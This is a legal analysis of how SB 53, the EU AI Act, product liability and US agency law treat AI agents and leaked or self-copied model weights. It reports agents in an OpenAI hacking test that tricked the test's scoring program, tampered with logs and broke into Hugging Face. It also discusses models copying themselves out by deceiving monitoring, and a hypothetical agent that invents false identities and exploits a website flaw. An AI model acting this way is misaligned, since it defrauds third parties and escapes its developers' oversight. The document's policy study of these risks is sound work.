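In California, the duty to manage risks from internal use clearly applied if the research model had passed SB 53's compute threshold. Whether OpenAI had to report the breach is less certain. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury
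- harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury.

No account of the breach describes harm on that scale. The fourth kind, which does not require harm, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law excludes tests designed to bring about such deception.

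Greenblatt describes agents that tried to trick the test's scoring program and tamper with logs. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception of its own staff, so the exclusion probably doesn't apply. OpenAI also called the incident a "warning shot", which makes it harder to argue that the breach revealed no increase in risk. So there is a good case that California's 15-day deadline applied, although a company could dispute almost every part of the definition.

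### Openly released weights

A developer that uploads a model's weights to a public repository places the model on the EU market and becomes its provider, but the company that hosts the repository does not. If the model is below the systemic-risk class, releasing it as open source can exempt the provider from keeping technical documentation for the authorities, preparing documentation for firms that build on the model and, if the provider is outside the EU, appointing a representative there. The provider still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the model's training data, because the weights reveal little about the data.

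To qualify for the exemptions, a provider must publish the model's weights along with information about its architecture and use, and the licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. A ban on commercial use disqualifies the licence, as does a requirement to get another licence once a product has a certain number of users. A provider also loses the exemptions if it makes money from access, for example by charging companies while academics use the model for free.

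The distilled model in case 4 could easily qualify. If the competitor published it under a suitable licence, the competitor would have to provide only the copyright policy and the data summary, however much of the Californian model's ability the distilled model had captured. This would change if the Commission discovered those abilities and placed the model in the strictest class.

The three exemptions don't apply to a model with systemic risk. The Commission justifies them on the grounds that open models benefit research and innovation and that publishing the weights provides transparency, but these benefits don't make a dangerous model safer. Outsiders can use published weights to remove a model's safeguards, and the provider can't take the release back. If the Californian developer published its model, which has twelve times the threshold compute, it would owe the full set of duties. It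 also couldn't avoid the systemic-risk classification by citing its safeguards, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way to manage a systemic risk, not as evidence that there is none.

One of those duties is to assess and reduce the model's risks throughout its lifecycle, which includes its use. The provider of an open-weight model can do this only partly, because it doesn't control the copies or even know where most of them are. If IBM discovered a serious flaw in Granite 3.1, for example, it would have to reach the makers of its 18 direct derivatives, the makers of the 128 that Laufer and colleagues found further down the family tree, and everyone who had downloaded a copy without publishing anything.

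A provider can do the most before it releases the weights. It can fine-tune the model as an attacker would, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, or leave dangerous material out of the training data. It can also offer the model through its own servers for some months before publishing the weights, so that it can watch how people misuse the model and fix problems that it could not fix in other people's copies.

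The provider can also check who downloads the model. The Commission allows reasonable security measures such as user verification, provided they don't unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. The provider would then have a list of people to warn if it found a flaw. But the licence must allow redistribution, so the list would cover only people who got the model directly from the provider.

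Licence terms offer some further control. The Commission accepts narrow restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger public safety, security or fundamental rights. But Laufer and colleagues found that licences tended to become more permissive as models passed from one modifier to the next, often in violation of the earlier terms. A ban on a dangerous use may therefore disappear from later licences after a few rounds of modification, even if it is still legally binding.

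After release, a provider can publish a corrected version, warn users, withdraw its own download and ask repositories to remove harmful derivatives. These steps are worth taking because many users will choose the newest version from a well-known source. But the old files still work, and someone who wants the flaw has no reason to update.

SB 53 has no general exemption for open-weight models. A developer must publish its transparency report by the time it releases a frontier model's weights, just as it would for a model it kept on its own servers.

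### Stolen and self-made copies

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to describe in its framework how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers by outsiders or insiders. The rule sets no minimum level of security and doesn't cover weights the developer has published.

The AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for a model with systemic risk and for the physical infrastructure around it. Companies that sign the more detailed code of practice must decide which attackers their defences should stop, including outside groups and disloyal employees, and must also guard against models that copy themselves. Their security commitments for a model end when they publish its weights or securely delete them. The commitments don't cover a model less capable than one already available for download, since a thief would gain little from stealing it.

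Large model files take longer to steal, which helps defenders somewhat. The Californian developer's model takes up two terabytes, or 1.6 × 10^13 bits. Copying it over a connection of one gigabit a second takes about four and a half hours. If the developer limits outgoing traffic from the servers that hold the weights to ten megabits a second, copying takes about 18 days, which gives its security staff much longer to notice. A thief who compressed the weights to four bits each could still copy them in less than five days, so the developer needs monitoring as well as a limit.

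The two jurisdictions differ more on reporting a theft. Under SB 53, theft of the weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If someone steals a copy of the Californian developer's model and nobody gets hurt, the developer probably has nothing to report under that part of the definition. If the model instead copies itself out by deceiving the company's monitoring, the incident may fall under the part on deception, which requires no injury. California's emergency office might therefore receive a report when the model copies itself but not when someone steals it, even though both copies contain the same weights and the thief may be more likely to misuse them.

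The EU code avoids this gap by treating the "(self-)exfiltration" of weights as a cybersecurity breach, with the same five-day deadline whether a person or the model made the copy. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the code's reporting commitments apply throughout the model's lifecycle and include taking corrective action. However, the code is voluntary. The Act still requires a company that hasn't signed to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but it doesn't set a number of days.

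The code also comes closest to imposing a duty that still applies to a copy after it is stolen. While an incident remains unresolved, a signatory must update the AI Office at least every four weeks. If the signatory never recovers the weights, then arguably the incident is never resolved and the updates must continue indefinitely. The signatory might reply that the incident ends once it has repaired the security flaw. Under either reading, it has to report but doesn't have to find or stop the copy.

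Someone who steals a model may have no AI safety duties. Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market. If someone steals an unreleased model and uploads it for anyone to download, neither the developer nor the thief clearly fits this definition, because the developer didn't place the model on the market and the thief didn't develop it. The Act also requires a commercial activity, and uploading a model for free may not count as one. In California, the thief is not a frontier developer because they haven't trained a frontier model.

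Criminal law still applies to the theft, and a thief who built a product with the stolen weights would take on some AI duties. Someone who used the weights in a chatbot and sold it in the EU could count as the provider of an AI system. China's rules for AI services offered to the public would apply to such a chatbot whatever the source of its weights. But neither the EU nor the Chinese rules would apply to someone who used the copy privately, for example to plan cyberattacks.

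If a model copied itself, there would be no thief to prosecute. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured the skills this would require, such as obtaining computing power and starting a working copy on another machine. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), it found that models had become much better at these tasks in simplified, controlled settings, but judged them unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. Real systems have defenders, and a model would have to complete every stage in a row without anyone stopping it.

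That caveat concerned the models of 2025. The agents in the Hugging Face breach worked across real systems for days, so some of the obstacles may have weakened since then. But the breach wasn't a test of self-replication, because the agents were trying to get credit on their test. OpenAI could also end the test runs and quarantine the research model's weights, which it couldn't do to a copy running on someone else's computers.

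Such a copy would also need expensive hardware. Two terabytes of weights would fill the memory of 25 chips with 80 gigabytes each, which would cost $1,200 a day to rent at $2 per chip-hour. A version compressed to four bits would still need seven chips, at about $340 a day. The cloud company renting out the chips might not know what was running on them. It could switch the copy off, but neither SB 53 nor the AI Act's rules for model providers require it to look for such copies.

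### A proposal to sort AI systems by ownership

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, have proposed a way to deal with AI systems that have no responsible owner. As Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes it, they sort systems by how risky they are and by whether a person or organisation answers for them. They borrow the idea from medieval English law, which treated owned dogs differently from wild animals, and name each group after an animal:

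| | Someone answers for it | Nobody clearly answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| **Low risk** | Pomeranian, such as a city's business-advice chatbot | Fox, such as an open-source model that thousands of developers copy and modify |
| **High risk** | Pit bull, such as a system that prioritises emergency-room patients | Wolf, such as a network of agents that earn money and create more agents |

Weinstock and his colleagues propose that owners answer for their AI agents, both low-risk ("Pomeranians") and high-risk ("pit bulls"), with closer regulation of the high-risk ones. Governments would largely tolerate low-risk agents without owners ("foxes"), although the creator of an open model could still be liable for sharing something malicious or for extreme carelessness. Regulation would aim to keep high-risk agents without owners ("wolves") away from anything dangerous.

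This approach is useful for case 6 because it does not depend on who trained the model or whether anyone placed it on a market. While the Californian developer holds the only copy, the model counts as a pit bull. A copy that sends itself to rented computers and runs there without an operator counts as a wolf, although its weights are identical. A law that attaches duties only to the model has no obvious way to treat the two copies differently.

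The stolen copy is harder to classify. The thief controls it, so it isn't ownerless in the ordinary sense, but the thief won't come forward to answer for it. If investigators identify the thief, the copy changes from a wolf to a pit bull, so its legal category would depend on the progress of a police investigation. The Hugging Face agents are also hard to classify. The magazine presents them as a version of the wolf scenario, but OpenAI was running them, admitted responsibility and could shut them down. They were more like a pit bull that had got off its lead, and calling them wolves might suggest that no company had to answer for what they did.

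Weinstock suggests digital "dog tags" that record an agent's owner, identity, permissions and capabilities. A thief would remove the tag, and a copy that an agent made of itself might never have one. Tags could still help if banks, cloud companies and other services refused to deal with untagged agents. Much of the practical burden would then shift from the developer, who can no longer control the copy, to these services, which can still limit what it does.

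Weinstock suggests that autonomous agents nobody can trace to a person should be liable in a similar way to corporations. This works less well in case 6. A corporation has a registered name, directors and usually property that a court can seize, but a self-made copy might have only an account with a cloud company. It could also start ten more copies before a court decided which one was the defendant. His other suggestions, an insurance pool funded by industry or a government compensation fund, would at least pay victims without anyone having to identify the agent first.

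If a shared fund replaced the original developer's responsibility, companies would have less reason to spend money guarding their weights, because the whole industry would pay when one company's weights got out. The fund could reduce this problem by charging companies with weaker security more, and by recovering its costs from a developer whose carelessness let the copy out. To recover those costs, it would first have to establish which company's model the copy came from.

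## Who answers for an agent built on someone else's model?

A runaway copy like the one in case 6 may have nobody to answer for it, but the purchasing agent in case 5 has three candidates: the Californian developer of the model, the Singaporean builder of the agent, and the customer who set it to work. An agent can do things that none of the three asked for or expected, so each can plausibly blame another.

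Two examples of harm show how much the answer varies. In the first, a corporate customer tells the agent to buy 200 office chairs as cheaply as possible. A German seller charges €200 a chair and gives new customers 20% off their first ten. The agent opens 20 accounts under invented names and orders ten chairs from each, so the seller loses €7,600 in discounts on the 19 extra accounts. In the second, a woman in Cologne uses the same agent to replace the battery of her electric bicycle. It orders one that is incompatible with her charger, and the resulting fire destroys her kitchen.

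### The agent's provider under the AI Act

The AI Act's definition of an AI system fits agents well, although the Act doesn't mention them by name and the Commission doesn't appear to have issued guidelines devoted to them. The definition covers a machine-based system that has some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs, including decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. The Singaporean builder turns the model into such a system by adding the scaffolding, the payment tools and the interface, and sells the result under its own name. If the Act applies to a firm in Singapore, the builder is therefore the provider of an AI system, even though it never changed the model's weights.

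The Californian developer remains the model's provider and must give the builder documentation about it. The company that ordered the chairs is a deployer, but the woman in Cologne is not, because the definition excludes personal, non-professional use.

The builder of an ordinary purchasing agent has only light duties under the Act. It must design the agent so that people who deal with it directly, such as a salesperson who answers its emails, know that they are dealing with AI. Most of the Act's requirements for AI systems apply only to high-risk ones, such as those that screen job applicants or judge whether people can repay a loan. The Act does not list buying office chairs as a high-risk use.

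The list is based on what a system is for, so an agent can become high-risk when someone puts it to a new use. Under Article 25 of the Act, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- makes a substantial modification to such a system, which remains high-risk
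- changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

If a recruitment firm connects the purchasing agent to a folder of CVs and has it rank job applicants, the firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It must manage the system's risks, write technical documentation, arrange human oversight and complete a formal assessment before using it. The Singaporean builder is no longer the provider of that system, but it must still give the recruitment firm the information and technical access it needs. The builder is exempt from this duty if it had clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system, which one sentence in its terms could do.

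A modification is substantial if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes its assessed purpose. This test doesn't depend on compute, so a firm that gives a high-risk agent a new tool could become its provider without training anything. The test suits agents much better than the one-third rule for models would, because a new tool can change an agent's behavior more than a lot of extra training can.

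The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring and credit. The duties for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts, now start on 2 August 2028.

Article 25 works less well when the agent itself makes the change. *Multi-Agent AI is Outpacing the Liability Frameworks Built for Single-Agent Systems* (Srinivasan, 2026) describes systems in which one agent receives a request, splits it into parts and passes them to agents from other companies. Nobody chose that combination of agents in advance, and the deployer may not know which ones worked on its behalf. If the purchasing agent called another firm's agent to judge the credit of private sellers, the system as a whole might be doing something high-risk, but it would be hard to name a person who had modified it or changed its purpose. The builder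 could reduce this uncertainty by blocking its product from calling any kind of outside agent that the builder hasn't approved in advance.

The AI Act also doesn't settle who pays for the €7,600 or the kitchen. The Commission proposed a separate directive on fault-based claims for harm from AI but withdrew it in 2025. Compensation therefore depends on national law and, for some kinds of harm, on the EU's new rules for defective products.

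### Defective agents as products

The Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by their defective products, even if they were not careless. It counts software as a product, whether the user installs it or uses it over the internet, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. The directive does not cover free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside a commercial activity.

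The woman in Cologne could claim against the Singaporean builder as the agent's manufacturer. She would have to show that the agent was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that this caused the fire. The builder might reply that the agent only gave her wrong information, which is not a product under the directive. That would be a decent defence if a chatbot had only recommended the battery, but it is weaker here because the agent chose and bought it.

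She may also have a claim against the Californian developer. A component's manufacturer is liable if a defect in the component made the whole product defective, and components include digital services that a product needs in order to work. The model most likely counts as a component, even though the builder accesses it through an interface. If the model misread the battery's specifications, she might be able to claim the full amount from either firm. If the model read them correctly and the builder's software ignored the result, only the builder's part was defective.

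The directive also deals with products that change after sale. Under the older rules, a manufacturer could often escape liability by showing that the defect didn't exist when it put the product on the market. That defence no longer works if the defect came from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control while it can supply updates itself, and over changes by others that it authorises or consents to. If the Californian developer replaced the model behind its interface and the agent then started choosing worse batteries, the builder would probably be liable even though it had changed nothing itself, because it had agreed to receive such updates.

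A firm that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then puts it back on the market, becomes a manufacturer itself. Where product-safety law has no threshold of its own, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer didn't foresee in its risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard or changes or increases an existing one. The modifier can avoid liability by proving that the defect lies in a part it didn't affect. In case 3, a fine-tuner that removes a model's refusals could therefore be liable for resulting injuries, even though training on a billion tokens is far too little to make it the provider of a new model under the AI Act.

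The German chair seller gets nothing from any of this, because it is a company and its loss was financial. The directive compensates natural persons for death, injury, damaged property and lost or corrupted data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes, and data used for professional purposes even if it also has private uses. Since agents mostly handle accounts, orders and payments, much of the harm they cause will probably be financial too.

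Manufacturers can still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A model developer could argue, for example, that no known test would have revealed the behaviour. But a court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect if the claimant has shown that one is likely and technical complexity makes proving it excessively difficult.

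The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. States may not make the rules stricter or more lenient except where the directive allows it, so the national versions should differ little. For example, a state may restrict the defence about undiscoverable defects. An agent sold before that date falls under the 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software, unless a later substantial modification makes it a new product.

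### American agency law

American law has no general statute on liability for AI agents, so lawyers start from older rules about people who act for others. Under these rules, a principal authorises an agent to act on its behalf and under its control. Mondaq's *Agentic AI Part II* explains how these rules might apply to software.

Actual authority comes from what the principal has told the agent. It can be express, as in an instruction or a permission setting, or implied, as when a user has repeatedly let the software do something without stepping in. The chair buyer expressly authorised the purchase of 200 chairs, but hardly the use of 20 invented names.

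Apparent authority depends on what the other side could reasonably believe. If a business puts an agent on its website, customers can usually take what it offers as the business's own offer. The belief must rest on something the principal did, and the German seller had never heard of the principal, so this doctrine helps it little. Ratification might help it more, because a principal that knowingly accepts the benefit of an unauthorised act can become bound by it. A buyer that learned of the false accounts and kept the discounted chairs would have a weak case for denying that it was bound.

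These rules are hard to apply to software. According to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), the Restatement of Agency, a summary of the law that American courts often follow, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, not as an agent. This matters for liability because a principal can sometimes escape it by showing that a human agent exceeded their authority, while a company that used an instrument cannot use that defense.

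Treating software as an instrument works well for contracts. Nearly every US state has adopted a uniform law under which "electronic agents" can form binding contracts even if no human reviewed them. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal similarly held Air Canada to what its website chatbot had told a passenger, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was in effect a separate entity responsible for its own mistakes. The chair buyer would also find it hard to disown the orders.

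It works less well for other harms, because owning a tool doesn't make someone liable for everything it does. An employer is liable for a wrong that an employee commits at work, even if the employer was careful. But Gabriel Weil, in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?*, points out that this doctrine applies only if the employee has broken a legal duty, and software currently has no legal duties. So the victim must prove that a company was negligent, meaning that its failure to take reasonable care caused the harm. Weil thinks this will often be difficult, because it is unclear what reasonable care in training and testing a leading model involves, and the defendant holds most of the evidence.

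The best-known American case about a company in the builder's position is *Mobley v. Workday*. Workday sells employers software that screens job applicants. A rejected applicant sued for discrimination, and a federal court in California let the claims proceed on the theory that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent. "Agent" here means the company, not its software. If the theory succeeds, a builder that takes over a function from its customers can be directly liable for how its product performs that function. But the ruling gives the German chair seller little to rely on, because it only let the claims proceed and it concerned anti-discrimination law, which treats employers' agents in a special way.

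### The defence of autonomy

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The model's developer, the agent's builder and the customer would all lose that defense.

Srinivasan objects that when systems from three companies interact, AB 316 doesn't specify which company loses the defence. Its wording seems to cover all three, since it applies to anyone who developed, modified or used the AI. The law's main weakness is that it removes a defence without creating a new liability. The seller must still prove negligence or some other wrong. Each company may still argue that it couldn't have foreseen the harm or that another company was more at fault, so all three could still win the case.

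Fault is harder to prove when more agents are involved. If the purchasing agent had obtained the false names from a second company's agent and the accounts from a third's, each company could show that its own product had done nothing harmful by itself. Courts have rules for defective components and for several wrongdoers who cause one injury, but Srinivasan argues that these rules assume fixed components and a traceable contribution from each party. She would require records of what passes between agents so that a court can reconstruct what happened. Those records would help with proof, but even with a complete record, a court may find that nobody acted unreasonably.

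Artzt and deVadoss, in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, would place legal duties on the organisation that delegated authority to the agent. If it lets the agent act without prior review, it should define in advance what the agent may do. They would also require decisions about jobs, housing and other essential interests to be reviewed by a person with the information, power and time to stop an action. This approach suits a company that connects an agent to its payroll. It is harder to apply to case 5, where both the customer and the builder gave the agent authority. The customer delegated the purchase, but the builder decided that the agent could open accounts without asking, and the customer may never have seen that setting.

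### The AI Agent Accountability Act

The problem of fault is most acute under hacking laws, because they generally require intent or knowledge. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers people who "intentionally" access a computer without authorisation. But an agent may break into a server because that is the quickest way to finish its task, without the knowledge of the company running it. Dickinson Wright describes two lawsuits that try to get around the intent requirement, both filed against OpenAI after its agents' break-ins. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a non-profit, sued under Californian laws on computer access and unfair competition. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and also sued its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally.

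On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would apply parts of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to an operator that knowingly runs an agent that "recklessly causes" hacking damage or loss. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack, but failed to add reasonable safeguards. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could ask courts to stop operators and developers from committing such offences.

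The bill would make it easier to hold a developer responsible because responsibility would depend on what the company knew and did about it, rather than on what it intended. A developer that has measured its model's hacking skills, as the largest ones do, could hardly claim that it had no reason to know about them. This could also discourage a less careful company from testing, although it would gain less by staying ignorant because the bill also covers what it "had reason to know".

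The provision on operators is less clear. In MeriTalk's summary, it is the agent that acts recklessly. Recklessness normally means knowing of a risk and ignoring it, and courts have no settled way of deciding whether software has done so. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, however, Hawley himself wrote that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way", which concerns the user's state of mind. Courts could apply that version much more easily, but it would cover fewer cases, since a user who had taken sensible precautions would not be liable however recklessly the agent behaved.

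Case 5 also shows how narrow the bill is. Opening accounts under false names on a public website is deceptive, but it may not count as unauthorised access to a computer, in which case the bill would not help the German seller. If the agent had broken into the seller's system to change the prices, the builder might be liable as the agent's developer and the customer as its operator. One of the first disputes would be whether "developer" also includes the Californian company, which made the model but not the agent.

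The bill is still only a proposal. The senators "announced" it, according to Hawley's press release, carried by Targeted News Service. On 18 November, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) listed it among several bills on hacking by agents, along with Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, and mentioned no vote on it. If it hasn't passed when a new Congress begins in January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. A separate bill by Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, the AI LEAD Act, would affect case 5 more broadly. It would classify AI systems as products and let people bring product liability claims when those systems cause harm, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Hawley's office.

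### What a contract can shift

While legislators discuss liability for developers, some vendors use their contracts to pass it to customers. Dickinson Wright quotes an unnamed large provider's updated commercial terms, which make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. In case 5, the Californian developer could impose such a term on the Singaporean builder, which could impose a similar one on its customers. The company that bought the chairs would then bear the risk of mistakes by two suppliers whose work it cannot inspect.

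Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* notes that manufacturers of physical goods relied on similar disclaimers until American courts stopped enforcing them in the twentieth century. Software companies still use them successfully. Most harm from software has been financial, and most of the people harmed had accepted the terms.

That second point is weaker for agents, because they often harm people who never agreed to any terms. The German seller has no contract with the Californian developer or the Singaporean builder, so their terms can't remove the seller's claims against them. A contract can require the customer to repay the developer for whatever the seller wins, but the developer must still pay the seller, and it bears the loss if the customer is insolvent.

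In the EU, even the woman in Cologne, who accepted the builder's terms, can still claim for the kitchen. The Product Liability Directive bars manufacturers from limiting or excluding their liability to an injured person by contract. Companies generally can't contract out of their duties to regulators under the AI Act either, though the Act lets them allocate those duties by agreement when one firm puts its own brand on another's high-risk system. A contract cannot transfer criminal liability. In a negligence case, the terms may count against the developer, because detailed clauses about its agents' mistakes show that it expected some.

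A draft bill by Senator Mark Warner would add core duties of loyalty and care that no contract could waive, according to FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents*. Companies that provide agents to consumers would have to act prudently, could not deal for their own benefit with a user's financial accounts, and would need the user's specific consent before handing authority to other agents. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that Warner introduced the bill as the AI AGENT Act on 21 July. It has little to do with the similarly named Hawley and Murphy bill. Because it would protect the agent's user, it would help the woman in Cologne, if she lived in America, more than it would help the chair seller.

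### Attributing an agent's conduct to people

Daniel Gervais, a law professor at Vanderbilt, and John Nay, a fellow at Stanford's Center for Legal Informatics, argue that when an agent misbehaves and nobody intended it to, courts can deal with the case without treating the agent as a person. Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own* sets out their reasoning. Courts have never been able to look into a defendant's mind, so they infer intent from conduct and hold people to the ordinary meaning of their words, whatever they privately meant. They also attribute intentions to corporations, which have no minds. A court can therefore treat an agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose without deciding whether the agent really intends anything.

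Gervais and Nay therefore separate status, meaning whether something is a legal person, from attribution, meaning how the law assigns intent and responsibility. An AI system can lack status, and its conduct can still count as the conduct of a developer, builder or user. To decide when a court should treat the conduct as intentional, they propose five factors:

- how far the system went beyond what a human directed
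- whether it kept pursuing its goal past obstacles
- whether its makers designed it to win people's trust
- how well anyone can explain or reconstruct its behaviour
- where it operates, for example in a high-risk setting or among vulnerable people.

The chair order scores highly on the first two factors, because the customer asked only for a low price and the agent invented one name after another to get it. The other three factors matter less, since this was an ordinary purchase and the agent's logs would probably explain what it did. A court could reasonably conclude that the false names were deliberate deception and that the seller need not prove what anyone at the three companies knew or intended.

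But the court would still have to decide whose deception it was, and this is the most serious problem with the proposal. The five factors help show that conduct was intentional, but not who should answer for it. The customer wanted cheap chairs, the builder sold a product that looks for discounts, and the developer trained a model to persist with its tasks. The comparison with corporations doesn't resolve this. When a court attributes intent to a company, some employee usually had that intent, and it is clear which company employed them. Here nobody intended to deceive, and three companies were involved in what the agent did. Srinivasan's chains of agents would involve even more companies.

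Gervais and Nay could answer that courts can divide responsibility according to who controlled what, as they already do in cases with several defendants. That is a fair reply for civil claims but a much weaker one for crimes. Keith (2026) reports in *Panel* that participants at a congressional panel in October warned against automatically assigning criminal intent to a developer because its agent did something unlawful.

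### Duties for the agent itself

Cullen O'Keefe would give agents legal duties of their own. He supports "law-following AI", the idea that developers should design agents to refuse illegal actions even when their users want them. O'Keefe (2025) explains in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* that this idea faces an initial problem. Laws impose duties on persons, and an agent isn't one, so strictly speaking it has no law to follow or break.

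One solution is a legal fiction in which an agent "breaks the law" if a human who did the same thing would have broken it. This needs no new legal category and matches how people already talk. O'Keefe accepts that the fiction is useful but prefers to impose actual duties on agents, without giving them rights, mainly because comparisons with humans will become strained. An agent can copy itself, delegate work to the copies, erase its own memory and deal with hundreds of people at once, and a jury may struggle to imagine a human doing the same. The fiction also fails for any law written only for AI, since no human could break it.

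His other reason is that an employer is liable for an employee's act only if the act was a wrong, so courts can apply the same rule to an agent only if the agent has duties it can breach. If agents had actual duties, the German seller could show that the agent had deceived it and then claim from the company the agent was working for, without proving that the company had been careless. This would fill the gap Weil identifies in current law.

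Weil's analysis also contains the best objection to giving agents their own duties. He compares an agent to a nightclub bouncer. The club is liable if the bouncer is too rough at the door and breaks a customer's arm, but not if he leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. If agents had duties, a company would probably be liable for one that broke the law to complete its assigned task, as the purchasing agent did. It would probably not be liable for an agent that pursued a goal it had accidentally acquired in training. Yet that kind of agent may be the most dangerous, and it would have no money to pay for the harm. The agent's separate duty would then let the company avoid liability that it can't avoid while the law treats the agent as its instrument.

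Legislators could close that gap by making companies liable for an agent's conduct whether or not the agent was doing its job. But the agent's own duty would then matter less, because the company would be liable anyway. O'Keefe's stronger argument, about design, is that a clear set of duties would give developers something definite to train agents to obey, and give courts a way to apply rules written for AI. A law could achieve much of this by requiring developers to build agents that refuse certain actions, without placing the duty on the agents themselves.

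Weil prefers strict liability for the developers of the most advanced AI, similar to the rule for people who keep wild animals. The developer would pay for the harm even if it had taken reasonable care, so nobody would need to decide what the agent intended or whether it was doing its job. Courts reserve this rule for activities that remain dangerous despite all precautions. Testing a model's hacking skills may well qualify, but it would be hard to argue that buying office chairs does.

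## Which country's rules apply when an AI acts across borders?

Strict liability, like every other rule described so far, belongs to a particular country or state. A court or regulator there can apply the rule only if something connects the case to that place. With AI, the likely connections are where the developer is established, where someone offers the model, where the servers run, where the user is, where someone uses the output, and where the harm occurs.

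In a variation on case 5, the parties and servers are in five different places. The Californian developer runs its model on servers in Oregon, and the Singaporean firm sells its purchasing agent worldwide. A furniture dealer in Hamburg asks the agent for the best price on 500 hardwood tables. The agent finds a flaw in the website of a supplier in Melbourne, reads the supplier's confidential price list and bargains the price down to the lowest figure on it. The supplier loses A$50,000 and does not know why.

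### Six possible connections

The developer's home country is the easiest of the six to identify. The authorities there can inspect the company's offices and seize its property. But they may care little about harm to foreigners, and a new company can choose to set up in a country with weak rules.

A law can instead apply based on where a company offers its model. Companies decide which markets to enter, so they can look up the rules in advance, and a regulator can threaten to shut them out. But this approach misses models that nobody offers to anyone.

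Server location is a poor guide to which country's rules should apply, since operators can move a conversation between data centres on different continents. The user's location works well for a chatbot, which mostly affects the person typing, but when an agent causes harm, the person harmed is often not its user. A rule based on where the output is used covers a company that runs its AI abroad and sends only the results into the country.

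Applying the rules of the country where the harm occurs most closely fits the purpose of safety rules, which is to prevent harm. It is also the hardest option for a company to plan for, because an agent can end up on a server in any country while carrying out a task.

### Market and output in the AI Act

Article 2 of the EU's AI Act uses several of these connections, but it treats models and systems differently. The provider of a general-purpose model has duties if it places the model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. Offering the model to German customers through an interface is enough, even if the servers are in Oregon.

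For AI systems, the Act goes further, covering deployers established or located in the Union, and providers and deployers elsewhere if "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". According to the Act's recitals, this stops European companies from avoiding the rules by having a contractor abroad run the system. If an employer in Dublin pays a firm in Manila to rank job applicants with AI, the Act covers the firm in Manila, even if it has never offered an AI product in Europe.

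The output rule doesn't mention models, so a developer that keeps its model off the EU market doesn't take on a model provider's duties just because somebody in Paris reads text it generated.

It is also unclear how the rule applies to agents. An employer who receives a ranking of job applicants uses that output. But if a customer in Brazil sends the purchasing agent to a seller in Munich, the seller only receives the agent's orders, and the customer is the one who uses them in the ordinary sense of the word. The recital's mention of protecting people in the Union supports a wider reading, in which affecting the seller counts as use. But the same recital refers to output that is "intended to be used in the Union", which suggests that someone in the Union must be meant to use the output, not just be harmed by it. The narrower reading seems better, and it excludes an agent that someone runs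 abroad and that harms a stranger in Europe.

A model provider based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing a model on the market there, unless the open-source exemption applies. The representative checks that the provider has drawn up its technical documentation, keeps a copy for ten years and answers requests from the AI Office. The Office can contact the representative instead of the provider. If the representative believes that the provider is breaking the rules, it must end the arrangement and tell the Office why.

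### When a developer excludes the EU

The developer might supply its model only to the builder in Singapore and sell nothing in Europe itself. If the builder then sells its agent in Germany, the model still reaches the EU market as part of the agent. In this situation, the European Commission normally treats the Californian developer as the model's provider (paragraphs 57 to 59 of its guidelines).

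An exception applies if the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded the model's distribution and use in the EU, including its use in systems meant for the EU market. A builder that sells a system containing the model there anyway becomes the model's provider.

That would be a heavy burden for the Singaporean firm. The model is far above the threshold for systemic risk, so the firm would have to notify the Commission, test the model for dangerous abilities and protect weights it has never seen, on servers it doesn't control. The exclusion rule makes the firm the provider even if it trains nothing, whereas becoming the provider by modifying the model would take about 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

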